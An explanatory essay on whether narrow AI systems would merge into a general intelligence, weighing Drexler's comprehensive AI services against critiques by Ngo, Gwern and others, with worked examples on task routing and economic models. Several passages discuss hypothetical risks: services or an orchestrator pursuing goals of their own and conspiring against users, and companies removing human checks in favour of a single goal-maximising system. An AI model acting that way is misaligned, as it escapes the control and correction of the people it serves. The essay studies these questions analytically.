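# Whether Narrow AI Systems Would Combine into One General Intelligence

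## What it would mean for narrow AI systems to combine

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI that does one kind of task, such as playing chess, filtering spam or planning routes. "Narrow" describes a system's range, not its skill, so a chess program that no human can beat is as narrow as a weak one. Many narrow systems now run side by side, and researchers disagree about whether they would ever form a single general intelligence, and about who or what would want them to. "Combine" could mean that a company replaces three programs with one, that a customer chains three programs together, or that two programs settle on a common aim. These are different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

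### Four terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines narrow AI as AI that does only one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. For example, Stockfish, a free chess program, finds a forced mate in a fraction of a second but cannot add up a grocery bill.

A general model is a single trained model that handles many unrelated kinds of task. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. An LLM is a neural network, in effect a huge collection of numbers called weights. Training on vast amounts of text adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next word well. The network can then use the same weights to draft a contract, explain a proof or translate a menu.

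Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task that people can routinely do. The definition does not require the AI to be a single model, so it does not rule out a combination of narrow systems. The best current general models are the usual candidates for AGI, but people disagree about whether any of them qualifies.

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of an aim. For example, given a bug report, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent in its glossary as a system that makes plans, adapts over several uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The glossary lists delegating tasks to other agents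 as one of these actions.

People use "agent" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard meaning. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own steps and tool use. Both definitions fit a system whose aim comes entirely from the user's request. Calling a system an agent therefore does little to establish whether it has lasting aims, or aims that nobody assigned to it.

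### Three ways of combining

Suppose a chess player in Lyon enters a tournament in Brno. The organisers write to her in Czech, the journey crosses at least two borders, and her first opponent has a hundred published games. She has three narrow systems: a translator, a route planner and a chess program.

One way to combine them is to build a single model that acquires the skills of all three. A developer could collect millions of translations, itineraries and chess moves from the three programs and train one network to reproduce them. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" is called distillation. The teacher is usually stronger overall, but here each teacher is stronger only at its own task. The developer could also train the network on the original data, or try to combine the weights of existing networks. If the training works, the player can use the new model alone and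 discard the three old programs.

Composition keeps the three programs distinct and has them pass work to one another. Another program, an orchestrator, sends the letter to the translator, extracts the venue and starting time from the French text, passes both to the route planner, sends the opponent's games to the chess program and assembles the results. No program learns anything in the process. The translator still can't analyse a chess opening, and if it gets the date wrong, the planner will return a route for the wrong day. Composition might still produce a system with a wide range of abilities. Eric Drexler has modelled advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task on request. Other researchers expect general ability to emerge from a network of agents even though no single agent has it, a possibility they call patchwork AGI.

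A common goal requires at least two agents, so the example needs changing. Suppose the player hires two software agents, a travel agent that aims for the cheapest journey and a coaching agent that aims for the most rest and preparation before round one. An overnight bus that arrives at six in the morning is ideal by the first standard and terrible by the second. The agents could keep their separate aims and negotiate each booking. Or they could be replaced by agents that both use one agreed score, in which an hour of sleep is worth a set number of euros, and that choose the bus only when it saves enough money to make up for the lost sleep. That is a goal merger, but it adds no skills, so the travel agent still can't play chess.

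### Who would want it

A developer would combine narrow systems to make a better product. There would be only one model to test, update and sell, and training on one task may improve performance at another. But the developer may have good reason to keep the systems separate if the combined model costs more to run or is worse at a particular task, such as chess.

A buyer wants a whole job done. The player in Lyon wants to arrive on the right day with something prepared against her opponent's favourite opening, and she would pay to avoid copying an address from one window to another. She doesn't care how many neural networks did the work. She will choose a general model or an orchestrated set of specialists, whichever serves her better for the price, so demand for complete jobs is weak evidence for either.

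The remaining possible motive is that combining would serve an agent's own goals. The coaching agent might achieve its aim better by striking a lasting bargain with the travel agent than by fighting over every ticket. A merger can also better serve an aim that a user typed in, provided the agent can represent the merger as an option and compare it with the alternatives.

A translation program does not meet that condition at all. It takes in a sentence, computes another sentence and stops. Lassiter and Bent sort the features of agents under five headings (interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time), and an ordinary translator has almost none of the features under any of them. Accuracy was the measure its developers used while they adjusted the weights, not a goal that the finished program uses to choose between courses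 of action. The program has no ranking of a world in which it joins up with a route planner against a world in which it does not. The chess program is a slightly harder case, because it does search for moves that lead to winning positions, but it scores only positions on a chessboard, not outcomes such as a merger. If either program ends up as part of something larger, a developer, a buyer or some other agent with a use for it will have put it there.

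### What "a single general intelligence" requires

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines intelligence in its glossary as "ability to accomplish goals". By that standard, thousands of specialist systems joined together, enough to cover most of what people do at work, would seem to be generally intelligent. A more demanding view holds that the way a system gets its answers matters as well.

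Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take a demanding view of intelligence. They separate capability, which is success at tasks, from intelligence, which is the use of a few compact ideas to solve many different problems. Their example of a compact idea is the inverse square law, under which doubling the distance from a source reduces the effect to a quarter. Physicists apply it to gravity, electrostatics, sound and light. The law omits nearly every detail of a particular case except what is needed for prediction, and someone who knows it can apply it to a new case by analogy, with small changes. A pocket calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or modify one to make a third, and adding more calculators does not provide these abilities. They write that a gifted mathematician is clearly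 not a "vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and is usually rather poor at calculation.

The tournament example illustrates what Krakauer and colleagues are looking for. A typical chess program and a typical route planner both step through possible sequences and score where they lead. A person who noticed this could try the same method on a third problem, such as the order in which to load a lorry. The two programs running side by side each contain the method, but neither contains the general idea that it could be used on other problems. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that LLMs have the same defect on a larger scale, though their stated position is only that emergent intelligence in LLMs is unproven.

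Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies that this standard would disqualify most people. In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), he proposes that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", made up of millions of specialised modules that each excel in their own domain but have no unifying principles and no shared way of representing the world. Drawing on the psychology of human expertise, he thinks experts succeed mostly by storing a huge number of patterns specific to their field, and look flexible because they have met so many variations before. If we call a surgeon or a chess champion intelligent on that basis, he argues, then to be consistent we must say the same of a machine built the same way.

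Kilov's best-known piece of evidence is an experiment that Gick and Holyoak published in 1980. Participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour. Participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups down many mined roads at once. The two problems have the same structure, but in one version of the experiment, where the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the answer, and perhaps only one of them did so by spotting the analogy unprompted. Kilov also cites a 1991 study by Novick and Holyoak in which students learned a method for one arithmetic puzzle and then tried others with the same structure. Even when hints told them which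 numbers corresponded, only 50 to 68% transferred the method.

These results weaken the idea that people routinely carry ideas from one field to another by analogy, but they fit the demanding view better than Kilov allows. When Gick and Holyoak told participants to use the story, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% reached a full or partial solution in another. People seem to be bad at noticing that an analogy is available, but a single sentence of instruction was enough for these participants to put an old idea to new use. Krakauer and colleagues identify this human ability to reorganise one's thinking in response to a few words as a mark of intelligence that nobody has yet demonstrated in an LLM.

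Some of the chess evidence is weaker still. Kilov cites two studies for the claim that experts reuse a familiar winning pattern and miss a better one, while less experienced players find it. In one, *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves. The familiar pattern reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But all the grandmasters found the shorter mate, compared with half of the international masters, 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters. Everyone who had missed it found it once the experimenters removed the familiar solution. In the other study, by Saariluoma, ten of twelve players missed the shorter solutions, and the exceptions were a master and a grandmaster. The more expert players were therefore less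 rigid, which is close to the opposite of what Kilov needs. The explanation gives him some support, though, because Bilalić and colleagues credit the grandmasters' flexibility to a larger and more finely divided stock of remembered patterns, which is much like the accumulation he describes.

Kilov grants that real transfer between fields happens, as with the inverse square law, but his argument has larger gaps. His studies bear on whether expertise counts as intelligence, whereas his claim is about *general* intelligence. We call a neurologist generally intelligent because she can also read a lease, comfort a child and, given some years, retrain as a cardiologist, rather than because of her neurology. The experiments measure how badly a finished skill carries over to a new task, not the capacity to acquire the next skill. A fixed set of modules lacks that capacity unless somebody keeps building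 new ones. Kilov also doesn't explain how the islands connect. Something has to recognise which module a problem belongs to, divide up a problem that belongs to several, and notice when it belongs to none. He mentions only "tenuous bridges", but much of what people mean by general intelligence may have to lie in those connections.

Still, Kilov seems right that requiring compact ideas is too strict, since people do most of their work without them. The requirement is more useful as a reminder to check how a combined system handles a problem that none of its parts was built for.

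### Three tests

A combination of narrow AI systems can have broad ability in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it can handle many unrelated kinds of task because some part handles each one. Three separate phone apps for translation, route planning and chess would meet this standard, and so would a single model that had learned all three. In the stronger sense, the combination can succeed at tasks outside every part's specialty, and AGI is the extreme case of this.

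Those three apps do nothing together, which is the reason for a test of joint action. To pass, the parts must contribute to one result, and the output of one must change what another does. The orchestrated trip to Brno passes. The test hardly applies to the single model, because it has no separate parts to coordinate.

To share a goal, the parts must also rank outcomes in the same way, so that each has reason to keep cooperating when circumstances change and no instruction arrives. The orchestrated specialists do not meet this condition, because the only goal in the arrangement is the player's, and the translator would work just as well for her opponent. A shared goal does not guarantee joint action. Bengio and colleagues use the term "miscoordination" for cases where actors, including AI agents, have the same goal but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. For example, a travel agent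 and a coaching agent with identical aims might each book her a seat on a different train.

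## Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services: the argument for specialised systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer whose earlier work was on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could come to do everything people hope or fear from it while remaining a collection of specialised systems. He was responding to a view then common among AI safety researchers, that advanced AI would arrive as a single agent that redesigns itself, becomes far more capable than people and pursues one goal across the whole world. Drexler pointed instead to companies that were selling translation, image recognition and search, and to engineers who were beginning to automate parts of AI research. If both trends continued, he argued, general intelligence would take the form of a growing stock of services, including services that build new ones. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

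A service in this sense has a bounded task but may have very broad knowledge. Drexler's usual example is translation. Knowing some chemistry, history and psychology would help a system translate a chemistry textbook or a memoir, so the best translator might know more than any human and still only translate. Drexler is therefore claiming only that each part of an advanced AI system will do one kind of job, not that it will be ignorant of everything outside its specialty.

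### Why specialists would do the work

Dividing labour lets human organisations achieve things that no individual could. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and they can all train at the same time because nobody has to understand bond prices to learn how molecules react. Drexler expects machine learning to follow the same pattern. Where bodies of knowledge have few links, developers can train separate systems in parallel and would gain little by training one system on everything.

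Drexler's analogy between human and machine specialisation is weaker than it looks. People specialise largely because they learn slowly and have only one working life, and Drexler himself gives slow learning as one reason people have to train in parallel. A neural network isn't limited to one working life. Drexler says that "analogous considerations apply" to machines but doesn't show that they are nearly as strong.

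Drexler's argument about doing the work, as opposed to learning it, depends less on human limits. A chemist planning a new process exchanges a lot of detailed information with other chemists, but the finance department needs little more than a cost and a date. Drexler thinks most complex work follows this pattern, with much more information exchanged within specialties than between them. The plant manager has to coordinate the specialties, which takes knowledge that overlaps only slightly with what the chemists and accountants know. A single undivided system built to do all of this work would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them.

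Drexler cites a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017 as evidence that machines, too, benefit from dividing labour. It contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to handle different peculiarities of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them specialties. The design increased model capacity by up to a thousand times. This is good evidence that specialisation helps, but poor evidence for separate services, because the experts were parts of one model that its developers trained as a whole. No customer could have bought one expert and used it alone, and a single general model could have the same internal structure.

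Drexler also argues that developers should build broad ability by training components in depth and reusing them in different systems. A self-driving car trained only on roads would encounter few children chasing balls into traffic and might handle them badly. Children often chase balls on playgrounds, so a component trained on human behaviour in many settings could better predict what they would do. Developers could then reuse that component in cars, household robots and anything else that has to deal with people. Drexler contrasts this with training one system from start to finish on driving, conversation and AI research together. In 2019 researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games, and he asked why anyone would expect an advantage from training one system on radically different tasks. But the ball example shows only that what a system learns on the playground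 is useful on the road, and a single model trained on both could also carry over that knowledge. Drexler expected the separate component to work better, but large language models have since weakened the case for that view.

Drexler also thinks cost is a reason to build specialised systems. Designers who optimise a machine for one job remove whatever that job doesn't need, which is why a racing car can't carry forty passengers. By the same reasoning, an efficient translation system won't plan routes, because each extra ability takes computing power that the customer would have to pay for.

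It is unclear what anyone would gain from a general agent, because people value AI for particular results, such as a proof, a spacecraft design or a patient who recovers, and none of these requires every ability at once. When someone wants a new kind of result, they need a way to develop the right service, which CAIS includes. Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS means the same as the "G" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. This makes CAIS as general as AGI by definition, but leaves open whether services would do the same work as well and as cheaply. Drexler argues that they would on ordinary engineering grounds. Developers can test a component separately, replace it without rebuilding everything else, and have one system look for faults in another's proposals. They can also reach CAIS by small steps,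 whereas he thought in 2019 that a self-improving general agent would need a conceptual breakthrough.

Drexler thought somebody would probably succeed in building a single general agent "unless actively prevented". Scientific curiosity and old ambitions would still attract people to the project, and advanced services would make it easier. But he claimed that the world would already have general AI by then, and would have little practical use for an agent that contained it all.

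### How services could cover a space of tasks

A large collection of specialised systems is useful only if each task reaches the right one. Drexler's proposal for matching them uses a technique that was already common in machine learning, in which a neural network represents something as a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. During training, the network learns to give similar things similar vectors, so two photographs of dogs end up close together in the resulting space, and a photograph of a lorry ends up far from both. Researchers had also trained networks to place two kinds of things in the same space, so that a picture of a dish, for example, is near its recipe.

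Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors in a shared space. One network turns each task into a vector that captures the kind of work, its subject and any limits, such as how quickly the answer has to arrive. Another network gives each service a vector, and developers train the two networks together so that each service lies close to the tasks it does well. When a new task comes in, the system calls the service whose vector is nearest. Drexler describes services as tiles because a versatile service covers a wide region of the space and a specialised one covers a small region. If the tiles cover the whole space, the collection has general ability, even if each tile is small.

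The three programs of the chess player from Lyon can again serve as an example. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, but suppose that four numbers are enough to measure how much a task involves language, travel, chess and tax law. The translator's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), the route planner's is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the chess program's is (0, 0, 1, 0). The organisers' letter mostly needs translating but also mentions a venue, so its vector is (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0).

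A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors of length one, as these are, you multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The total is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The letter scores 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96 with the translator, 0.28 with the route planner and 0 with the chess program. If the system calls a service only when the score is at least 0.7, the letter goes to the translator.

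| Task | Translator | Route planner | Chess program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the letter | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 | The system calls the translator |
| Work out the tax on prize money | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | No service is close enough |
| Prepare the whole trip | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | No service is close enough |

The tax task has the vector (0.28, 0, 0, 0.96), because some of the rules are in Czech but most of the difficulty is legal. It falls in a gap between the tiles. Drexler's answer is to build a new service when such a gap appears. Behind the ordinary services he imagines a layer of systems that specialise in learning new tasks quickly. Each covers a large region, but the first customer has to wait, and somebody has to supply training data and pay for the computing. If that fails too, a deeper and slower layer of systems carries out AI research and can look for new network designs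 and training methods. Once one of these layers has produced a tax service, the next chess player with prize money gets an answer at once. A smaller gap costs less to fill. If the next letter comes in Slovak, the Czech translator is close to what is needed, and the system can use it as the starting point for further training.

The lookup itself is practical. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers. This shows that a computer can search the space quickly, but not that a network could place unfamiliar tasks in it accurately. Mistakes matter little when a retailer recommends products. Drexler thinks tiling is a useful way to picture general ability even if engineers find a better way to match tasks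 with services.

The last row of the table is harder for Drexler. Preparing the whole trip involves language, travel and chess in equal parts, so its score with each service is only 0.58. The player already has a service for each part, so building a new one that translates, plans routes and plays chess would be a waste, even though distance alone makes this look like another gap, as it did with the tax task. The job needs an orchestrator, and finding the nearest service doesn't provide one. Drexler says some services will specialise in coordinating others, so much of the system's general intelligence will have to be in those services.

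### General ability without a single agent

Drexler argues that a collection of services would not amount to one very large agent, even if it could do everything. His argument starts with a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways must act as though it had a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Safety researchers had often used the theorem to argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as if it were single-mindedly pursuing some goal.

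Drexler replies that trivial systems meet the conditions too. An agent that never acts is consistent, and so is one that acts once, because it has no second choice that could conflict with the first. A translation system can't violate them either, however clever it is, because it only applies a fixed function. The theorem also applies only to individual agents, and there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several.

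An old puzzle about voting illustrates the difficulty. Suppose three booking services vote on how the chess player should travel. The service that minimises cost ranks the bus first, then the train, then the plane. The one that maximises sleep ranks the train first, then the plane, then the bus. The one that guards against delays ranks the plane first, then the bus, then the train. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three services rank the bus above the train, two rank the train above the plane, and two rank the plane above the bus. No utility function fits those group choices, because the bus would need a higher number than the train, the train than the plane, and the plane than the bus.

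Drexler argues that a group of services gives its user options that a single agent doesn't, such as asking one service for a plan and a competing service what is wrong with it. Anyone who treats the two services as one entity assumes this is impossible. He also thinks it would be hard for such services to conspire against their users, partly because a fixed function can't negotiate.

All of this shows that a system of services *need not* be a single agent, but not that it won't become one. If a developer made all three booking services use the same score, the voting puzzle would disappear. Drexler accepts this point, writing that people could combine services into anything up to a unitary AGI, and that agent-like behaviour might also emerge without anyone intending it, as it did in our evolutionary ancestors. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*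 quotes, he said that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

If the services don't supply an overall goal, people have to. Drexler expects people to keep that role because strategy differs from tactics. A missile defence system or a trading program has to respond faster than any person can, so competition will force people to hand over those tactical decisions. A strategy takes months or years to carry out, so choosing well matters more than choosing quickly. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose among them by gut feeling. People can also control strategy and still allow for quick reactions. American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades, provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler concludes that senior decision-makers would take on growing risks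 for shrinking benefits if they gave up the final choice, and that most will refuse to give it up.

### Tasks that resist division

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed early criticism in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed that services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that outperformed humans at nearly everything. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. He disagreed with Drexler about what would come next, expecting the first strongly superhuman general system to be an agent with open-ended goals.

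Ngo's main objection is that many tasks can't be divided between separate services. While writing his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on much of what he knew about other subjects, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the prose. He accepts that an advanced system might have parts, but doubts that people could specify what each part does, or even understand how the parts communicate, without making the system much worse than one that had learned its own internal organisation. He points out that systems trained end to end were already outperforming systems that people had designed piece by piece.

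Drexler's best reply is that services can be large. His definition lets a developer treat "understand this report and write a criticism of it" as one service, with a beginning and an end. He also allows components to share internal representations instead of passing written messages. But this reply weakens his argument for specialised systems, because a service that can read, reason, remember and write about any subject is most of the way to being a general model. Calling it a "service" describes how people use it instead of how narrow it is. Ngo similarly complains that a fuzzy idea of AGI has given way to a fuzzy idea of a service.

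Ngo also argues that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service, a medical service and a travel service all need to understand language and reason about causes, it would be wasteful to build those abilities three times. A single system that had them, and could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person does, wouldn't need retraining for each job. Drexler can answer that the three services could all call on one shared language component, much as his cars and household robots share a component that predicts human behaviour. This defence of specialisation gets weaker the more of the work the shared component does. If it does 90%, the services are mostly one general system with small specialised additions.

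Ngo's criticism is strongest on coordination. Combining services to do something new requires a broad understanding of the world, he says, and a large project also requires plans that span its full length. A system that allocates other services on that scale no longer looks bounded or short-sighted, and if it has goals of its own, it can use every other service to pursue them. In his report, however, Drexler divides coordination into smaller jobs, such as asking users what they want, choosing services, supplying resources and checking quality, and says that each is limited in scope and duration. Ngo anticipated this reply, and thought the real disagreement was over whether a coordinator divided in that way could compete with an undivided one.

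The chess player's trip suggests that he was right to focus there. Someone has to notice that a train arriving at nine is no use if the letter says registration closes at eight. The translator has no reason to check the timetable, and the route planner never sees the letter. Kilov's archipelago of experts had the same gap. Drexler is right that managers need only a little of what their specialists know, but they need a little of nearly everything, and they have to know which parts matter.

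### Would competition turn services into agents?

Other critics think services might work well but still be replaced by a unified agent. Scott Alexander, who reviewed Drexler's report on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, found much of it to be common sense in hindsight. But he expected that if services were less effective than a unified agent, people would eventually feel pressure to build the agent, and he said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler rejects the premise, since he thinks services would be at least as effective.

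The fullest argument that people wouldn't be satisfied with AI that only gives advice comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern was responding to an older proposal by Holden Karnofsky for "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, calculating and displaying the best route but leaving the driving to you. Gwern thinks customers would rather reach their destination without driving, and that an investor would prefer a program that makes money to one that gives excellent advice about a price that will be gone in microseconds.

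Human checks also slow automated work. If a check takes half the time of each trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps you don't speed up limit the gain from speeding up the others. As the software improves, a company gains more by removing the person who does the check.

Speed is only part of the problem, as Gwern shows with the history of "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly relied on the programs to suggest moves and won by choosing well among them. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, were increasingly deciding games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. This is awkward for Drexler's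 view of strategy, in which a person picks from a menu of excellent options, because advanced chess players did the same and their choices eventually made the results worse.

But chess players agree about what counts as winning. The people who run a government or a hospital often don't agree on their goals, and Drexler's case for human choice depends partly on this uncertainty about what people want. An AI system that is better at predicting consequences still can't determine how much waiting time is worth one extra operating theatre unless somebody has settled what the hospital is for. I think the comparison therefore supports only a smaller claim than Drexler's, which is that people have a lasting reason to choose the ends but much less reason to choose the means. Where the end is already a single number, there may be little left for them to do. Ngo's example is a chief executive who can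 no longer improve on an AI system's advice. The company could drop the executive, connect its narrow systems and give the combined system a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Gwern's second argument, about intelligence, is that a system learns more efficiently if it can act, because it can choose which data to study, which part of a picture to examine and how long to think. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It also leaves out the cost of building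 and running the ability to act, which was Drexler's reason for expecting designers to remove it.

A service can act in the way Gwern describes. A chess program that decides which line to examine next is acting in this sense, but it has no goal outside the game. Drexler's report allows services to be agents and to build them. Gwern's essay is strong evidence that useful systems will act for themselves, but much weaker evidence that one system will do everything, because autonomous specialists would satisfy all the pressures it describes.

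*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument that applies only to broader systems. If someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, the tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A coordinating service that keeps a list of available systems could propose this if it appears on the list, but a route planner could not, because its plans consist only of roads.

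### What the economic comparison measures

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, tries to estimate the economic stakes by comparing two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that make human workers and researchers more productive but never replace them. In Agent World, AI can do the work itself, and companies can make as many copies as their computing power allows. Sytsma used a standard type of growth model, in which new ideas raise productivity and more researchers produce more ideas. He ran it many times with different assumptions.

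Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Sytsma variously puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three times, about 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. A steady 3.8-point advantage would make it only about twice as large after twenty years, so the larger figures probably reflect a minority of runs with explosive growth, in some of which Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude bigger. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, because Agent World had inefficient agents and too little computing power.

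Sytsma acknowledges that the set-up determines the direction of the result. Human population growth limits Tool World by definition, but not Agent World. The model also assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs little. The figures are still a useful estimate of how strongly companies and governments might want to take people out of the loop.

Comparing Tool World with Agent World is less useful for choosing between Drexler and his critics. Tool World has narrow systems and human workers who can't be replaced, whereas Drexler expected services to automate every human task, including AI research. An economy of autonomous specialists that could be copied at will would get much of Agent World's growth without any general agents. The 3.8 points measure the value of replacing people, which nobody in this debate doubts is large.

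### The generalist as a specialist

Drexler returned to the subject in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay from around June 2025. By then large language models were doing a wide range of tasks he had expected separate services to do. He admits that in 2019 he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs", since the report came out before GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He also says that training models to learn everything at once had "proved unexpectedly powerful".

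Drexler attributes the success of large general models mainly to the difficulty of organising specialists. Building a good cardiology model requires cardiologists to choose the data and judge the answers, but cardiologists work in hospitals rather than AI companies, and few know how to train a neural network. It was easier for a well-funded company to build a bigger general model than to find and coordinate experts in hundreds of fields. He expects this obstacle to shrink as AI assistants help experts build their own models and as general models learn to pass work to specialised ones.

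The main change is the role of the large model. Drexler now expects large models to specialise in understanding requests, keeping track of context and reasoning at a high level, while smaller models provide depth in particular fields and handle most of the work. He writes that "generality itself becomes a specialty". He compares the large model to the main contractor for an aircraft, which relies on a long chain of specialised suppliers. His example from AI is Biomni, a system from a Stanford group in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Many of those parts are ordinary software or collections of data, so Biomni is better evidence that general models benefit from tools than that they need other AI models.

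Drexler also has a new argument, based on the computing needed for training. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (its weights) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers get the best results when they increase the two together, so a model ten times as large needs ten times as much text and about a hundred times as much computing. The computing that trains one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. Together, the 100 models would have ten times as many parameters as the large one, and the 10,000 would have a hundred times as many. Drexler takes this as a measure of how much more knowledge they could hold.

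The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the text needed for training. By the same rule, each of the 100 smaller models needs a tenth as much text as the large one, so together they need ten times as much. If developers can't find that much new text, the models will have to share it, and much of their extra capacity will hold the same knowledge, such as how to read and write English. Drexler says that his comparison covers only computing and that finding data and expertise costs extra, but for many fields those may be the larger costs. His evidence that industry is already making the change is also thin. It is mostly an AI-written summary that he reproduces in a footnote, with a warning that he hasn't checked it and that nobody should cite its details as facts.

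Drexler still expects AGI to be an ecosystem and not one enormous model, because he thinks any practical system will have to reflect the way human knowledge divides into fields. His account of coordination has changed a great deal. In 2019 he described it as a set of limited jobs that needed little knowledge of the specialties, with tasks matched to services by the distances between vectors. The orchestrator he described in 2025 has broad understanding and holds a whole project in view, which is close to what Ngo said it would need. Drexler still maintains that it can do without encyclopaedic knowledge, because asking good questions matters more than knowing the answers, and that developers could deliberately limit its knowledge. He also concedes that a model with few other abilities could direct enormous resources if it were good at orchestration. How much work remains for the specialists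 then depends on how often the orchestrator does better by consulting one of them than by answering itself.

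## General models that replaced specialised ones in language and mathematics

General models now do much of the work in language and competition mathematics that specialised systems once did. The history of both fields can therefore show whether general ability came from combining narrow systems or from something else.

### One model for many language tasks

Until about 2018, a company that wanted software to translate, summarise and classify text usually needed three programs, because each could do only one of these tasks. Engineers trained the translator on matching sentences in two languages, the summariser on articles with their summaries, and the classifier on texts that people had labelled, for example as praise or complaint. Each program learned how language works largely from scratch.

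BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, let developers share part of this work. Google trained it once on a large amount of unlabelled text, and developers then fine-tuned a copy for each task, adjusting it with a much smaller set of labelled examples. Each task still needed a separate model, and researchers soon trained further versions on text from particular fields. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* describes the spread of biomedical models such as BioBERT and BioGPT, and a common belief that training on a field's own text would always beat general training. Early results supported that belief. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that the first generation of these models had an "unambiguous advantage" when trained on text from the field.

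Larger models that predict the next word made most of the separate copies unnecessary. Ordinary text contains many implicit examples of language tasks. A web page may print a Czech sentence above its English translation, a long article may end with a summary, and a hotel review may end with a number of stars. A network that predicts all of these endings well has to translate, summarise and classify. Developers then trained such models to follow instructions, so a user could ask for a translation in plain words or put a few examples in the request, without changing the weights. The general model learned to translate and summarise from text that people had mostly written for other reasons, and nobody had to join an existing translator to an existing summariser.

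### Finance: BloombergGPT against GPT-4

In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, and trained it on a mixture of financial and general text. Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and gave GPT-4 the same number of worked examples in its prompt. They also included small models that other researchers had trained for one task each.

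| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and short posts towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a chain of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

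The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses correct answers or adds wrong ones.

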